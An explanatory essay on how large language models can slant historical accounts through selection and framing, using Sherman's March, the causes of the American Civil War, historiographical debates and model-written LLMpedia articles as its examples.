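# Ideological bias and the choice of historical facts in large language models

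## How a true account can still be slanted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Ideological bias in a model is a consistent tendency for its text to favour one political or moral outlook. On historical subjects, this bias sometimes produces factual errors, but a person or a model can also give readers a lopsided picture of an event using only true statements. The American Civil War (1861–65) is a useful running example because Americans have argued over how to tell its history ever since it ended. In that war, the United States, or Union, defeated eleven Southern states that had broken away to form the Confederacy.

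Take two short summaries of one episode, Sherman's March to the Sea.

> In November 1864 the Union general William T. Sherman led about 60,000 soldiers out of Atlanta and across Georgia. They burned or seized the food that families had stored for the winter, ransacked homes, and shot horses and mules they had no use for. At Ebenezer Creek one of Sherman's generals removed a bridge before the freed people following his column could cross, and many drowned. Sherman put the damage at $100 million, most of it "simple waste and destruction".

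> In November 1864 the Union general William T. Sherman led about 60,000 soldiers out of Atlanta and across Georgia to show that the Confederate government could not protect its people. His army levelled no towns, left most houses standing and seldom attacked white civilians. Enslaved people greeted the soldiers as emancipators. The campaign ended with the capture of Savannah and caused fewer than 3,000 casualties, compared with 51,000 in three days at Gettysburg.

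Both accounts are accurate and draw on the same sources. The New Georgia Encyclopedia reports that the winter food was lost and that attacks on white civilians were rare. The casualty comparison comes from the American Battlefield Trust's *Sherman's March to the Sea*, which also describes the ransacked homes and the drownings. Ashdown and Caudill's *Sherman's March to the Sea* mentions both the dead mules and the surviving houses. Sherman gave the damage estimate in his official report of 1 January 1865, which the history blog Iron Brigader reproduces.

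### Falsehood, selection, framing, interpretation

A false statement is relatively easy to correct. According to folklore, Sherman burned thousands of houses across Georgia. Ashdown and Caudill cite recent studies that contradict this, and a reader who looks up those studies can reject the claim.

Selection is the choice of which true facts to include and which to leave out. It explains most of the difference between the two summaries. Checking sentences one at a time can't reveal it, because every sentence is true. A checker has to know what else the author could have included.

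Framing is the wording, order and emphasis that make one reading of the facts more prominent. It can affect readers even when two authors include the same facts. Sherman's orders told his men to "forage liberally on the country", but also to stay out of houses and leave families some food. Soldiers often ignored these limits. One author might write that Sherman ordered his men to respect private homes, though many disobeyed. Another might write that Sherman's men ransacked private homes, despite his orders. Readers of the two versions will probably form different opinions of Sherman.

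An interpretation is a claim about why people acted, what caused an event, or how to judge it. The American Battlefield Trust argues that Sherman destroyed property on his march through Georgia to end the war with as few deaths as possible, and calls the march "nearly bloodless". The New Georgia Encyclopedia opens by calling it "the most destructive campaign against a civilian population" of the war. These descriptions can both be true, since the first refers to casualties and the second to burned food and frightened people. But each implies that the harm it describes is the one that matters, and no single document can settle which does.

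### Carr's argument and the reply to it

In *What is History?* (1961), the British historian E. H. Carr argued that even a careful author cannot avoid selecting facts. He rejected the idea that historians first collect the facts and then interpret them, writing that "the facts speak only when the historian calls on them." Millions of people have crossed the Rubicon, a small Italian river, but historians care about one crossing, Julius Caesar's, because they have decided that it mattered.

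Carr gave the example of a gingerbread seller whom an angry mob kicked to death over a petty dispute at a fair in Stalybridge in 1850. An eyewitness described the killing in his memoirs, but Carr had never seen a historian mention it until George Kitson Clark cited it in a series of lectures. Carr thought the citation made the killing a candidate for the status of historical fact, which it would gain only if other historians accepted the interpretation Kitson Clark had used it to support.

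Carr's longer example shows how successive selections can slant an account. Gustav Stresemann, Germany's foreign minister in the 1920s, left 300 boxes of papers. His secretary, Bernhardt, published three volumes from them and favoured the dealings with Western powers, which had gone well, over those with the Soviet Union, which had seemed to achieve little. An English translator then cut perhaps a third of Bernhardt's selection, reducing the Soviet material further. Even the original boxes held Stresemann's own records of his conversations, in which he does most of the talking and always argues better than the Soviet ambassador. Carr accused none of these people of forgery. Each made a reasonable choice, but together their choices gave English readers the impression that Stresemann paid almost no attention to the Soviet Union.

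Carr rejected the idea that one selection of facts is as good as another. A mountain looks different from different angles, he wrote, but it doesn't follow that it has no shape, or infinitely many. He also held that historians must bring in all the known facts that bear on their theme, so anyone who portrays the Victorians as moral and rational has to deal with what happened at Stalybridge.

Geoffrey Elton answered Carr in 1967 by arguing that good historians set their beliefs aside and let the truth emerge from the documents. Richard J. Evans, writing in Prospect's *The future of history* (1997), found this unconvincing, partly because Elton's own work on Tudor government so plainly followed his liking for strong states. Evans argued instead that a document's contents limit how anyone can read it, and that others can check them. He told the story of a young historian who quoted a German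 industrialist as wanting to merge the bourgeois right and the Nazi party. Another historian checked the letter and found a "not" that the quotation lacked. Evans also held that some rules bind historians whatever their politics, including one against omitting material that damages their own argument. He thought Carr had broken this rule in his fourteen-volume history of Soviet Russia, which examined Bolshevik planning theory in minute detail but almost completely neglected the violence of the civil war and the suppression of the opposition.

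The two men disagree less than their reputations suggest. In *The Two Faces of E.H. Carr*, Evans writes that the part of Carr's case historians have most widely accepted is that all historical writing has a subjective element. Evans adds a usable test, which is whether an account leaves out a known fact that bears on the question and cuts against the impression the account gives. Both summaries above fail this test as answers to "What was the March to the Sea?", but the favourable one does reasonably well as an answer to "How many soldiers were lost in the march?", whether or not it mentions the drownings. Whether an account passes depends on the question, which is one reason people disagree about what a neutral answer would contain.

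### Consensus, revision, denial and false balance

Historical consensus is what most specialists hold after examining the sources. Agreement alone doesn't give it authority. As Evans pointed out in Prospect, historians in Stalin's Russia also had agreed rules for handling documents. Consensus deserves weight where historians are free to check one another's sources and say when those sources don't support a claim.

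Historical accounts also change. The National Endowment for the Humanities traces the revision of history back 2,500 years, to Herodotus and Thucydides, and Tucker, in *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, notes that in this sense every historian who does research is a revisionist. But when the Civil War historian James McPherson defended revision as normal practice, the American Historical Association (2003) printed a letter objecting that "revisionist history" usually means ignoring, distorting or falsifying evidence for ideological ends. Ordinary revision changes an account to fit the evidence, while denial, of which Holocaust denial is the standard example, rejects or fabricates evidence to protect a conclusion.

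False balance, which is easy to mistake for fairness, means presenting a well-supported account and a poorly supported one as equally valid. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) scores models' answers about 500 contested events and grades false balance separately from sanitisation, which means softening or omitting the grave facts of an event while still mentioning it. One of the events is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a Soviet waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals, while officials kept silent or spoke of a small industrial accident. A sanitised answer would mention an accident but leave out the contaminated villages. A falsely balanced one would describe the villages, give the official account, and leave the reader to choose between them. Historians still argue in good faith about many aspects of the American Civil War, but not about whether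 secession had little to do with slavery, so an answer that treats that as an open question is falsely balanced.

### Where a slant can enter a model's answer

A model's answer passes through several rounds of selection, rather as Stresemann's papers did.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the web. OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers published their training data. Its main pretraining collection is about four terabytes, according to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. If the pretraining text contains far more accounts of burned barns than of freed people, the model will tend to write about burned barns. Developers also filter the text beforehand, so their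 choices already affect the model at this stage.

Post-training is later training on examples, ratings or written principles that shapes how the model answers. OLMo 3's post-training began with sample dialogues to imitate, then used pairs of answers with one marked as better. Whoever writes the samples or picks the better answer can favor certain facts, quite possibly without noticing. If an evaluator prefers answers about Sherman that mention emancipation, the model will learn to mention it, given enough examples.

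The remaining influences act after training and don't change the model itself. A system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer or operator, placed before the user's message. If a museum instructs its chatbot to avoid upsetting visitors, the chatbot's answers might leave out the drownings at Ebenezer Creek. Retrieval fetches web pages or documents for the model to use, so a search engine's ranking can determine whether an answer starts from the "most destructive" campaign or the "nearly bloodless" one. Two products built on the same model can therefore give different accounts of the same events.

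The last source of slant is the user's wording. A question such as "Why was Sherman a war criminal?" largely determines which facts the model will select. Ortu and colleagues measured how much wording can matter in five medium-sized models, using other language models as judges. Under neutral prompts, the judges placed 11% to 32% of answers outside the factual account, depending on the model. When the prompts asked for the distorted version, the range was 81% to 97%. These higher figures mostly measure compliance. They show a good deal about prompted bias, which appears because a user or operator asked for a viewpoint, but little about latent bias, which is slant in a model's default answers.

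### Two explanations for latent bias

One explanation for the default slant is that models repeat the balance of their training text. If so, a base model should already lean the way the finished product does, and models from rival companies should lean alike, since they learn from similar web pages. The slant should also vary by topic as the training text does, even on obscure subjects that no developer has thought about.

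The other explanation is that the slant comes from corrections by developers, who know that the web is full of prejudice and discredited stories and train their models not to repeat them. If so, the base model and the finished model should differ, most of all on subjects that worry developers, such as race and slavery. Companies with different policies should produce models with different slants, even from similar text. Some corrections would also go too far, for example by leading a model to mention slavery in an answer about railway gauges.

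There is evidence for each explanation, though so far it comes from present-day politics and not from history. Ceron and colleagues compared the stances in training documents with those of the resulting models on eight policy issues, and found an average correlation of 0.88. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions. These results fit the training-text explanation, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the pretraining collections they studied resemble one another even more closely (0.96 on average). A model would therefore correlate well with almost any of them, even one it wasn't trained on. Post-training data is also text, and it was more lopsided than the pretraining data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one in pretraining and by more than six to one in the sample dialogues used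 for post-training.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave seven small models, each in a base and a post-trained version, descriptions of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed no significant preference about China, while its post-trained version favoured China at odds of roughly eighteen to one. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would guess from the developer's country. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, so much of the evidence comes from Qwen. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge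 that base models may hold biases that a forced choice between two countries does not reveal.

Both explanations could be right about different subjects, with corrections having more influence where developers have paid attention and training text having more influence elsewhere. The Civil War is a good test because one of its best-known distortions is old and well documented. This is the Lost Cause, the postwar interpretation that presents the Confederate cause as honourable and not centred on slavery. If training text has more influence, a period model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen year, should reproduce what people of that era believed about the war, and a modern base model should treat the Lost Cause much as its post-trained version does. If developers' corrections have more influence, the Lost Cause should appear readily in the base model's answers and rarely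 after post-training.

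## What is settled and what is disputed about the American Civil War

To judge whether a model repeats the Lost Cause, a reader needs to know which claims about the war specialists accept and which they still dispute. When asking what caused the war, it helps to separate why eleven states left the Union from why their leaving led to war. Specialists agree that slavery was the central reason for secession, but they agree much less about whether anyone could have prevented the fighting.

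In November 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency for the Republicans, a new party that wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories but did not propose to abolish it in the states where it existed. Before he took office in March 1861, seven states, from South Carolina to Texas, seceded and formed the Confederacy. In April Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter, a federal fort in Charleston harbour, and Lincoln called for troops. Virginia, Arkansas, North Carolina and Tennessee then joined the Confederacy. Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky and Missouri, which also allowed slavery, stayed in the Union.

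### The reasons the seceding states gave

South Carolina's convention voted to secede on 20 December 1860 and then published a declaration of its reasons. The original printing, which appears in the Atlanta History Center's *Declaration of the Immediate Causes which Induce and Justify the Secession* (2020), is dated 24 December, though some transcriptions give the date of the vote. Mississippi, Georgia and Texas also issued declarations, and the American Battlefield Trust's *The Declaration of Causes of Seceding States* contains all four texts.

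Mississippi's delegates were the bluntest, writing in the second sentence of their declaration that their position was "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". Nearly all the rest lists what the North had done against slavery, from keeping it out of the territories to sheltering people who had escaped. They valued the property at stake at four billion dollars.

South Carolina's declaration looks the most like an argument about states' rights. In its first half, the delegates set out a constitutional theory that the states had joined the Union as sovereign powers under a compact, and that if some states broke it, the others could leave. But the breach they complained of was the refusal of northern states to return people who had escaped from slavery. They also objected that New York's courts no longer let slaveholders bring enslaved people through the state, and that some states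 had let Black men become citizens and vote. In each case, the delegates were objecting to a northern state's use of its own powers, while claiming a right to secede for their own state.

Georgia and Texas did raise other grievances, but both tied them to slavery. Georgia's delegates wrote several paragraphs about federal favours to northern business, including bounties for fishing boats and the cost of lighthouses. They claimed that northern manufacturers, having lost the argument over tariffs, had taken up the antislavery cause to find new allies. The Texans complained that the federal government had failed to protect settlers from Native American raids and Mexican bandits. They claimed that Congress had refused Texas money for defence "for the sole reason that she is a slave-holding State".

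It is hard to see what the delegates would have gained by exaggerating the role of slavery in these declarations, although politicians don't always give their real reasons. The delegates were writing partly for foreign readers, and Britain, whose support the Confederacy badly wanted, had abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s. A stronger objection is that only four of the eleven Confederate states issued declarations of this kind, all of them among the first seven to secede. The declarations are weaker evidence about Virginia or Tennessee, where voters or delegates had rejected secession before Fort Sumter. They also can't show why any particular private enlisted.

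Alexander Stephens, the Confederacy's vice president, gave the same explanation to a cheering crowd in Savannah in his *Corner Stone Speech* of 21 March 1861. He said the status of Black people had been "the immediate cause of the late rupture and present revolution". He argued that Thomas Jefferson and most of his generation had been mistaken in believing that slavery was wrong in principle. The new government's cornerstone, he said, was the "great truth" that Black people were not the equals of white people and that slavery was their natural condition. The text comes from a newspaper reporter, who warned that it was only a sketch of the main points, so the wording of any single phrase may not be exact. But Stephens developed the argument at length, with comparisons to Galileo and Adam Smith, and the reporter is unlikely to have invented all of that.

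The Confederate constitution is less open to doubts about wording. Its drafters copied most of the US Constitution, so their changes are a fair guide to what they cared about. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Confederate Constitution* prints the significant changes in bold, and Gillman, Graber and Whittington's edition, *The Constitution of the Confederate States of America*, also includes the clauses on slavery. Congress could pass no law "denying or impairing the right of property in negro slaves", and any new territory had to allow slavery. Citizens could travel with enslaved people through every Confederate state. This settled South Carolina's quarrel with New York in the slaveholder's favour by taking a power away from the states.

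The same constitution banned the import of enslaved people from abroad. Defenders of the Confederacy sometimes cite this as a sign of moderation, although US law had banned the trade since 1808 and the Confederate ban exempted the slave states still in the Union. It is harder to say how the rest of the document would have worked because, as Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Confederate Constitution* points out, the Confederacy never governed under it in peacetime.

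### The Lost Cause, as its holders put it

The name "Lost Cause" comes from Edward Pollard, an editor of the *Richmond Examiner* during the war, who published *The Lost Cause: A New Southern History of the War of the Confederates* in 1866. Pollard described North and South as two different civilisations competing for power. In his account, slavery marked the line between them but was not what they were really fighting about. He doubted that "slavery" was the right word for what he considered the mildest system of servitude in the world.

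Stephens made a similar argument in *A Constitutional View of the Late War Between the States* (1868–70). Seven years after the Savannah speech, he wrote that slavery had only been the issue over which a conflict between two theories of government, one federal and one centralised, finally led to war. Pollard shifted in the opposite direction, arguing in *The Lost Cause Regained* (1868) that the South had really fought for white supremacy and could still secure it.

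Former officers such as Jubal Early spread the milder version through memoirs and veterans' societies. The United Daughters of the Confederacy, a women's heritage organisation founded in 1894, took it into schools. In a guide published around 1920, its former historian, Mildred Rutherford, told schools and libraries to reject any textbook that said the South had fought to keep its slaves.

Someone who holds this view might argue as follows. The states made the Union and never gave up the right to leave it. The North had more people and more money, used the federal government for its own benefit, and in 1860 elected a president who won no votes in most of the states that later seceded. Southerners left as the colonies had left Britain, and fought because an army invaded them. Most Confederate soldiers owned no slaves. Lincoln himself said that he wasn't fighting to end slavery, and his Emancipation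 Proclamation left slavery alone in the loyal states. The Confederates lost to greater numbers, and their courage deserves honour.

Many of those sentences are true, so for each main fact we should ask what a writer who relies on it leaves out.

### Lincoln's letter and the limits of emancipation

In August 1862 the newspaper editor Horace Greeley publicly accused Lincoln of moving too slowly on emancipation. Lincoln replied in *To Horace Greeley* that his "paramount object in this struggle is to save the Union", and that if he could do so without freeing any slaves, he would. The letter is good evidence of the Union government's official war aim. It has little bearing on why South Carolina had seceded twenty months earlier, since two sides in a war can have different reasons for fighting.

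People who quote the letter also tend to stop before its last sentence, where Lincoln says he still personally wishes "that all men everywhere could be free". And they leave out that he had already proposed emancipation to his cabinet. He did so on 22 July, a month before he wrote to Greeley, according to the Abraham Lincoln Presidential Library and Museum's *The Emancipation Proclamation*. His secretary of state, William Seward, had advised him to wait for a battlefield victory before announcing it. With that background, the letter looks more like an attempt to prepare a divided public for a step Lincoln had decided to take than like a sign of indifference to slavery.

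The Emancipation Proclamation did have the limits that Lost Cause writers describe. It applied only to states that had seceded, as the National Archives explains, and exempted parts of the Confederacy that Union troops already held. The freedom it promised also depended on a Union victory. Lincoln issued it as a military measure, and his powers as commander in chief gave him no clear authority over slaveholders in Kentucky, who were not at war with him. The limits therefore show that emancipation was partly a way to win the war, and that the Union had slaveholders too. But a writer who mentions only these limits leaves out that the Union army freed enslaved people as it advanced and enlisted Black soldiers, and that in December 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in Kentucky as well.

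### Tariffs

The argument from tariffs starts with the $53,188,000 that import duties raised in 1860, almost 95% of the federal government's tax receipts, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Tariffs and the American Civil War*. Planters had a real grievance, because they sold cotton abroad and had to buy either imported goods or northern ones whose prices the duties kept high. South Carolina had come close to an armed clash with the federal government over the tariff in 1832–33, and according to the same essay, the tariff played an important part in the early development of secessionist theory.

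The dates don't fit the claim that tariffs caused secession. The tariff of 1857 set the lowest rates since just after the War of 1812, as Jacksonian America's *This Tariff Debate Is So Taxing* (2021) notes, and secession came three years later. The Morrill Tariff, which raised rates again, passed the House of Representatives in May 1860 but did not become law until March 1861, after seven states had seceded. In Imperial & Global Forum's *Debunking the Civil War Tariff Myth* (2015), the historian Marc-William Palen argues that secession caused the tariff, because Southern senators had the votes to block it until they resigned. Georgia's delegates complained about northern business but considered the tariff question settled. They wrote that the country had put protection on trial "and condemned it" with the low-tariff act of 1846.

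In *The Civil War's Forgotten Transatlantic Tariff Debate*, Palen traces the tariff explanation to Britain, where free trade was popular and the new American duties were not. He describes British newspapers speculating in early 1861 that the Morrill Tariff had caused secession. But Southerners had raised the grievance themselves. In an address that South Carolina's convention issued to the other slaveholding states, the politician Robert Barnwell Rhett complained at length about northern taxation. Even this grievance overlapped with slavery. According to Jacksonian America, some white Southerners feared that the government would spend tariff revenue on gradual emancipation and on sending freed people abroad.

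### How many Southerners owned slaves

People cite two figures about slaveholding in 1860, both correct and both from that year's census. One is that 1.4% of free Americans owned slaves, and the other is that roughly 31% of free families in the Confederate states did.

The smaller figure is 393,975 slaveholders divided by 27,233,198 free people, using the totals in Snopes' *Did Only 1.4 Percent of White Americans Own Slaves in 1860?* (2019). For the larger figure, the history blog Dead Confederates (2011) divides 316,632 slaveholders in the eleven Confederate states by just over a million free households. The slaveholder counts differ because some 77,000 owners lived outside the Confederacy, mostly in the slave states that stayed in the Union. If anything, this difference narrows the gap between the two figures. Almost all of the gap comes from the denominator, which changes from the whole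 country to the Confederate states and from individuals to households.

The effect of each change is easier to see when the changes are made separately. The Snopes table gives a national total of 5,155,608 families. The History Guy's *Slaves as a Percentage of the U.S. Population* lists 9,103,332 inhabitants of the Confederate states, of whom 3,521,110 were enslaved, which leaves about 5.6 million free people.

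| Slaveholders in 1860 as a share of | Free individuals | Free families |
|---|---|---|
| the whole United States | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| the eleven Confederate states | 5.7% | about 31% |

Moving down the table, from the whole country to the future Confederacy, multiplies the share of slaveholders by about four. Nearly four-fifths of free Americans lived outside the future Confederacy, most of them in states where owning a slave was illegal, so the national figure includes many people, such as farmers in Vermont, who have no bearing on how common slaveholding was in Georgia. Moving across, from individuals to households, multiplies the figure by more than five, because census-takers usually listed one owner per household, the head. A planter with a wife and four children therefore counts as one slaveholder and five non-slaveholders, although all six lived off the labor of the same enslaved workers.

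The right figure depends on the question. The 1.4% is the chance that a free American picked at random legally owned another person, which few people want to know. Someone asking how widely slavery reached into the society that seceded needs the family figure, which also shows that more than two-thirds of families owned no slaves. Most owners were not large planters. Nearly half held fewer than five people, and 88% held fewer than twenty, according to *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States*.

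The share of families that held slaves also varied by state, which neither average shows. *1860 Census Population* lists it as 20% in Arkansas, 35% in Alabama, 37% in Georgia and nearly half in Mississippi. The seven states that seceded before Lincoln took office had the seven highest shares in the country, though Texas, the lowest of them, was less than a percentage point above North Carolina. Ranking states by their grievances over tariffs would probably not match the order of secession as well.

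Figures about soldiers raise the same problem. *Non-Slaveholders' Stake in Defending the "Peculiar Institution"* (Hall, 2011) reports that Confederate heritage groups often claim that only 2% to 5% of soldiers owned slaves. Most soldiers were young men, who seldom owned much. In *General Lee's Army* (2008), the historian Joseph Glatthaar found that slightly more than one in ten of the army's 1861 volunteers owned slaves, and that 36% either owned slaves or lived with relatives who did.

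### How historians have explained the war

Professional historians have not always treated slavery as the main cause of the war. Charles and Mary Beard, in *The Rise of American Civilization* (1927), described the war as a second American revolution, in which northern industrialists took power from southern planters. In their account, slavery mattered mainly as the labour system behind one of two economic interests. The theory does not easily explain why many northern merchants and textile manufacturers who made their money from cotton pressed hard for compromise in 1860.

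In the 1930s and 1940s James G. Randall and Avery Craven argued that the war was needless. Randall blamed what he called a "blundering generation" of politicians, and Craven blamed abolitionist and secessionist agitators for turning manageable disagreements into moral absolutes. Both men wrote after the First World War, which many Americans had come to regard as a pointless slaughter, and their work reflects that view. Historians call them revisionists in the ordinary sense that they reinterpreted the past. Neither falsified evidence, but their work tended to make slavery look like a problem that time would have solved.

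Arthur Schlesinger Jr. replied in 1949 that anyone who thinks better politicians could have avoided the war should say what those politicians ought to have done. He considered possibilities such as the South giving up slavery by itself or the North paying for emancipation, and found none of them likely. Later research made it harder to believe that slavery was gentle or dying out. Kenneth Stampp's *The Peculiar Institution* (1956) documented how much slavery depended on force, and economic historians found that it was profitable right up to the war. In *Apostles of Disunion* (2001), Charles Dew examined the speeches and letters of the men whom the first seceding states sent to win over the other slave states, and found that they were mostly about slavery and race.

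In 2011 the historian Edward Ayers wrote in *Nearly half of Americans identify states' rights as the primary cause* that virtually all textbooks and prominent historians had emphasised slavery for decades. He still gave states' rights an important role, as "the language of secession". That seems about right for South Carolina's declaration, which uses constitutional language to make a complaint about slavery.

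### What specialists still dispute

Historians still disagree about why so many men without slaves fought for the Confederacy. Some stress that slavery gave every white man a status above every Black person, and that many poorer farmers hoped to buy slaves or feared a slave revolt. Others put more weight on the desire to defend home against an invading army, or on pressure from neighbours. The Confederacy also conscripted men from April 1862, and later that year its Congress exempted one white man on each plantation with twenty or more slaves, which poorer soldiers bitterly resented.

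Confederate soldiers' own writing doesn't settle whether they fought for slavery. James McPherson, in *For Cause and Comrades* (1997), read the letters and diaries of 429 Confederate soldiers and found that only 20% openly defended slavery as a reason to fight. The share was 33% among men from slaveholding families and 12% among the rest. McPherson thought most soldiers took slavery for granted and saw no need to argue for it. That is plausible, but their silence could also mean that slavery wasn't on their minds.

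Historians still disagree about whether the war could have been avoided. Michael Holt's *The Political Crisis of the 1850s* (1978) emphasised the collapse of the old party system, which had given voters in both sections other issues to fight over. If that collapse was partly accidental, the war was too. But the sums involved make a negotiated settlement look less likely. Georgia's delegates valued enslaved people at three billion dollars, more than fifty years of federal tax receipts at the 1860 level. Lincoln did propose paying slaveholders in the loyal states for gradual emancipation, but even Delaware, with fewer than 1,800 enslaved people, turned him down. Donald Trump's claim in January 2024 that the war "could have been negotiated" therefore concerns a disputed question, though defending it would require saying what the two sides could have agreed on.

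Specialists also disagree about how much Union soldiers came to care about emancipation, and how to divide credit for it between Lincoln and the enslaved people who fled to his armies. These disputes don't change the settled explanation of why the first seven states seceded.

### What the public believes

Public opinion has often been far from this consensus. In a poll by the Pew Research Center (2011), 48% of Americans said that the war was mainly about states' rights and 38% that it was mainly about slavery, while 9% volunteered that it was about both equally. According to *What Caused the Civil War?* (Heimlich, 2011), about 60% of those under 30 chose states' rights, and slavery was the more common answer only among people 65 and older.

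Many people who believe the South seceded over states' rights probably learned it at school. The sociologist James Loewen wrote in Learning for Justice that he had asked several thousand teachers at his talks why the South seceded, and 55% to 75% of each audience voted for states' rights. These were informal shows of hands, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

Poll results depend considerably on wording. In the same month as Pew's survey, a poll in CNN's *Civil War still divides Americans* asked about the motives of Confederate leaders, and 52% said the leaders had seceded to keep slavery legal. People answering Pew's question could think of the whole war and everyone in it, which may be why fewer of them gave answers about slavery.

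Opinion seems to have shifted since 2011. YouGov's *Nearly half of Americans think North shares responsibility for Civil War* (2015) had slavery ahead of states' rights by 41% to 33%. In June 2023 YouGov found 56% for slavery and 28% for states' rights, the newest national figures comparable with Pew's. Part of the difference from 2011 could come from YouGov's use of an online panel, but that can't explain the fifteen-point rise in the share naming slavery between the two YouGov polls. The 2023 gap between the parties was modest, with 62% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans naming slavery. It was wider between people who had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 (68%) and those who had voted for Trump (50%), as The New Republic reported.

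It reported those numbers because of an answer Nikki Haley, a former governor of South Carolina, gave while running for president. When a voter asked her in December 2023 what had caused the war, she spoke about the role of government and people's rights without mentioning slavery. She later said that "of course" the war was about slavery (Jacobson, 2024, *A primer on Civil War history*).

In November 2025, the Winthrop Poll (2025) asked 1,434 people in her home state, South Carolina, whether the war was mainly about slavery, mainly about states' rights, or about both equally. Of these, 27% chose slavery, 17% chose states' rights and 49% chose both. Pew had not offered "both" as an option, so the two polls can't show whether South Carolinians differ from other Americans. The "both" answer was about as popular with Democrats (46%) as with Republicans (53%), and with Black respondents (47%)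 as with white ones (49%). The poll didn't record what people meant by it. Some may have meant that the states claimed a right to keep slavery, as the convention of 1860 wrote, and others that slavery was only half the cause.

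## What language models write about the Civil War

Historians have begun to test language models on Civil War documents. In *Generative AI and Civil War Primary Sources*, Mujic (2025) experimented with using them to transcribe, annotate and interpret nineteenth-century handwriting, and considered how much historical knowledge a model needs for that work. A mistake in this work can matter as much as the missing "not" that Evans described, but a historian who has the manuscript can catch it. Most people who ask a model about the war have no manuscript to check its account against, so they can't see what it left out.

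Saeed and Razniewski (2026) built *LLMpedia*, an online encyclopedia written by language models. It contains complete articles on the Civil War that anyone can read and compare. Each model started with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and wrote an article full of links. The linked names became the subjects of further articles, which had their own links. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote about a million articles this way. Llama 3.3-70B, from Meta, and a version of DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote about 120,000 each. LLMpedia is not a thorough audit of how models explain the war, which would ask many models what caused it, in many different wordings, and have historians grade the answers.

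The models had no access to the web or any documents, so retrieval can't explain what they wrote. But all three had gone through post-training, so the influence of training text can't be separated from that of developers' corrections using their articles alone.

### Which cause comes first

DeepSeek's version of LLMpedia's *American Civil War* article comes closest to the historical consensus. The opening paragraph gives the status of slavery, particularly its spread into new territories, as "the central cause of the war".

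Llama's version of LLMpedia's *American Civil War* attributes the war to "a combination of factors", namely slavery, states' rights, and economic and cultural differences. Its version of *Civil War* gives the same list. Both list slavery first, but neither says that it mattered more than the other causes, or that the dispute over states' rights was mostly about slavery. Readers could easily conclude, as half of South Carolinians did in the Winthrop Poll, that slavery and states' rights mattered equally.

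GPT-5-mini's version of LLMpedia's *American Civil War* never uses the word "slavery" in its section on causes, although the section mentions the Missouri Compromise, the Fugitive Slave Act, the Kansas–Nebraska Act and the Dred Scott decision, all of which concerned slavery. The general causes it describes are territorial expansion, economic differences between New England and the Deep South, and disputes over tariffs and public works. Readers who know that the Kansas–Nebraska Act let settlers vote on whether to allow slavery can infer the connection to slavery, but newcomers would learn that tariffs contributed to the war and have to guess what Dred Scott's case was about. The article does discuss slavery later, in a section on emancipation.

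GPT-5-mini wrote several articles on the war under different titles, which LLMpedia's check for duplicates failed to merge. They differ on its causes, so the evidence above isn't enough to conclude that the model plays down slavery. *United States Civil War* gives the origins as "constitutional disputes, sectional tensions, and competing economic interests", again without slavery. *Civil War (United States)*, *Civil War (1861–1865)* and *American Civil War (1861–1865)* list slavery first, alongside causes that include territorial expansion and states' rights. *Civil War (American)* also lists slavery first, but doesn't include states' rights among the causes.

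Two of these six articles leave out slavery, but the six are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often GPT-5-mini does this. They do show that the model's accounts of the war vary. Its instructions were the same each time, so the differences must come from the title, the section headings that the model drafted before writing, or chance. Llama's accounts vary too. In LLMpedia's *War of the South*, Llama attributed secession to "the desire to preserve and expand slavery", although the title might suggest a Confederate version of events.

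LLMpedia's instructions may explain part of the omission. They required 50 to 100 links in an article on a famous subject, with at least three to five in every sentence. Only proper nouns could be linked, and general concepts such as "government" and "economy" were specifically excluded. These rules encourage a model to write "Kansas–Nebraska Act" but not "slavery". But Llama and DeepSeek had the same instructions and still named slavery as a cause, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

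### The Lost Cause and the historians

All three models reject the Lost Cause when writing about it directly. In its version of LLMpedia's *Lost Cause of the Confederacy*, GPT-5-mini credits historians with documenting "the centrality of slavery and racial ideology to secession". A lack of information therefore doesn't explain why the model omitted this point when explaining the causes of the war, and a quiz on the facts would probably not have revealed the omission.

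The models differ more in the evidence they mention. Of the three versions of LLMpedia's *Lost Cause of the Confederacy*, only DeepSeek's cites the secession declarations and Stephens's Corner Stone Speech. Llama's mentions that the Confederate constitution protected slavery. GPT-5-mini's refers only to plantation records, slave narratives and unspecified legal documents, which are good evidence of what slavery was like but weaker evidence of why states seceded.

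GPT-5-mini and Llama both include the cavalry general J. E. B. Stuart among the veterans who promoted the Lost Cause after the war, although he died of a battle wound in May 1864. One likely reason is that Stuart's name often appears beside those of Robert E. Lee and Stonewall Jackson, which makes it a probable next item in a list of famous Confederates. None of the three articles mentions Jubal Early, who did much to spread the Lost Cause.

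GPT-5-mini does name Early in LLMpedia's *Historiography of the American Civil War*, but the article also includes Lincoln, Jefferson Davis, Grant and Sherman among "generations of historians". Grant and Sherman wrote memoirs and Davis wrote a history of the Confederacy, so those three could arguably count as historians, but Lincoln died six days after Lee's surrender, before he could write a history of the war. The article also omits the secession declarations and the Corner Stone Speech, even though LLMpedia reached the subject through a link in its article on Stephens, who gave that speech.

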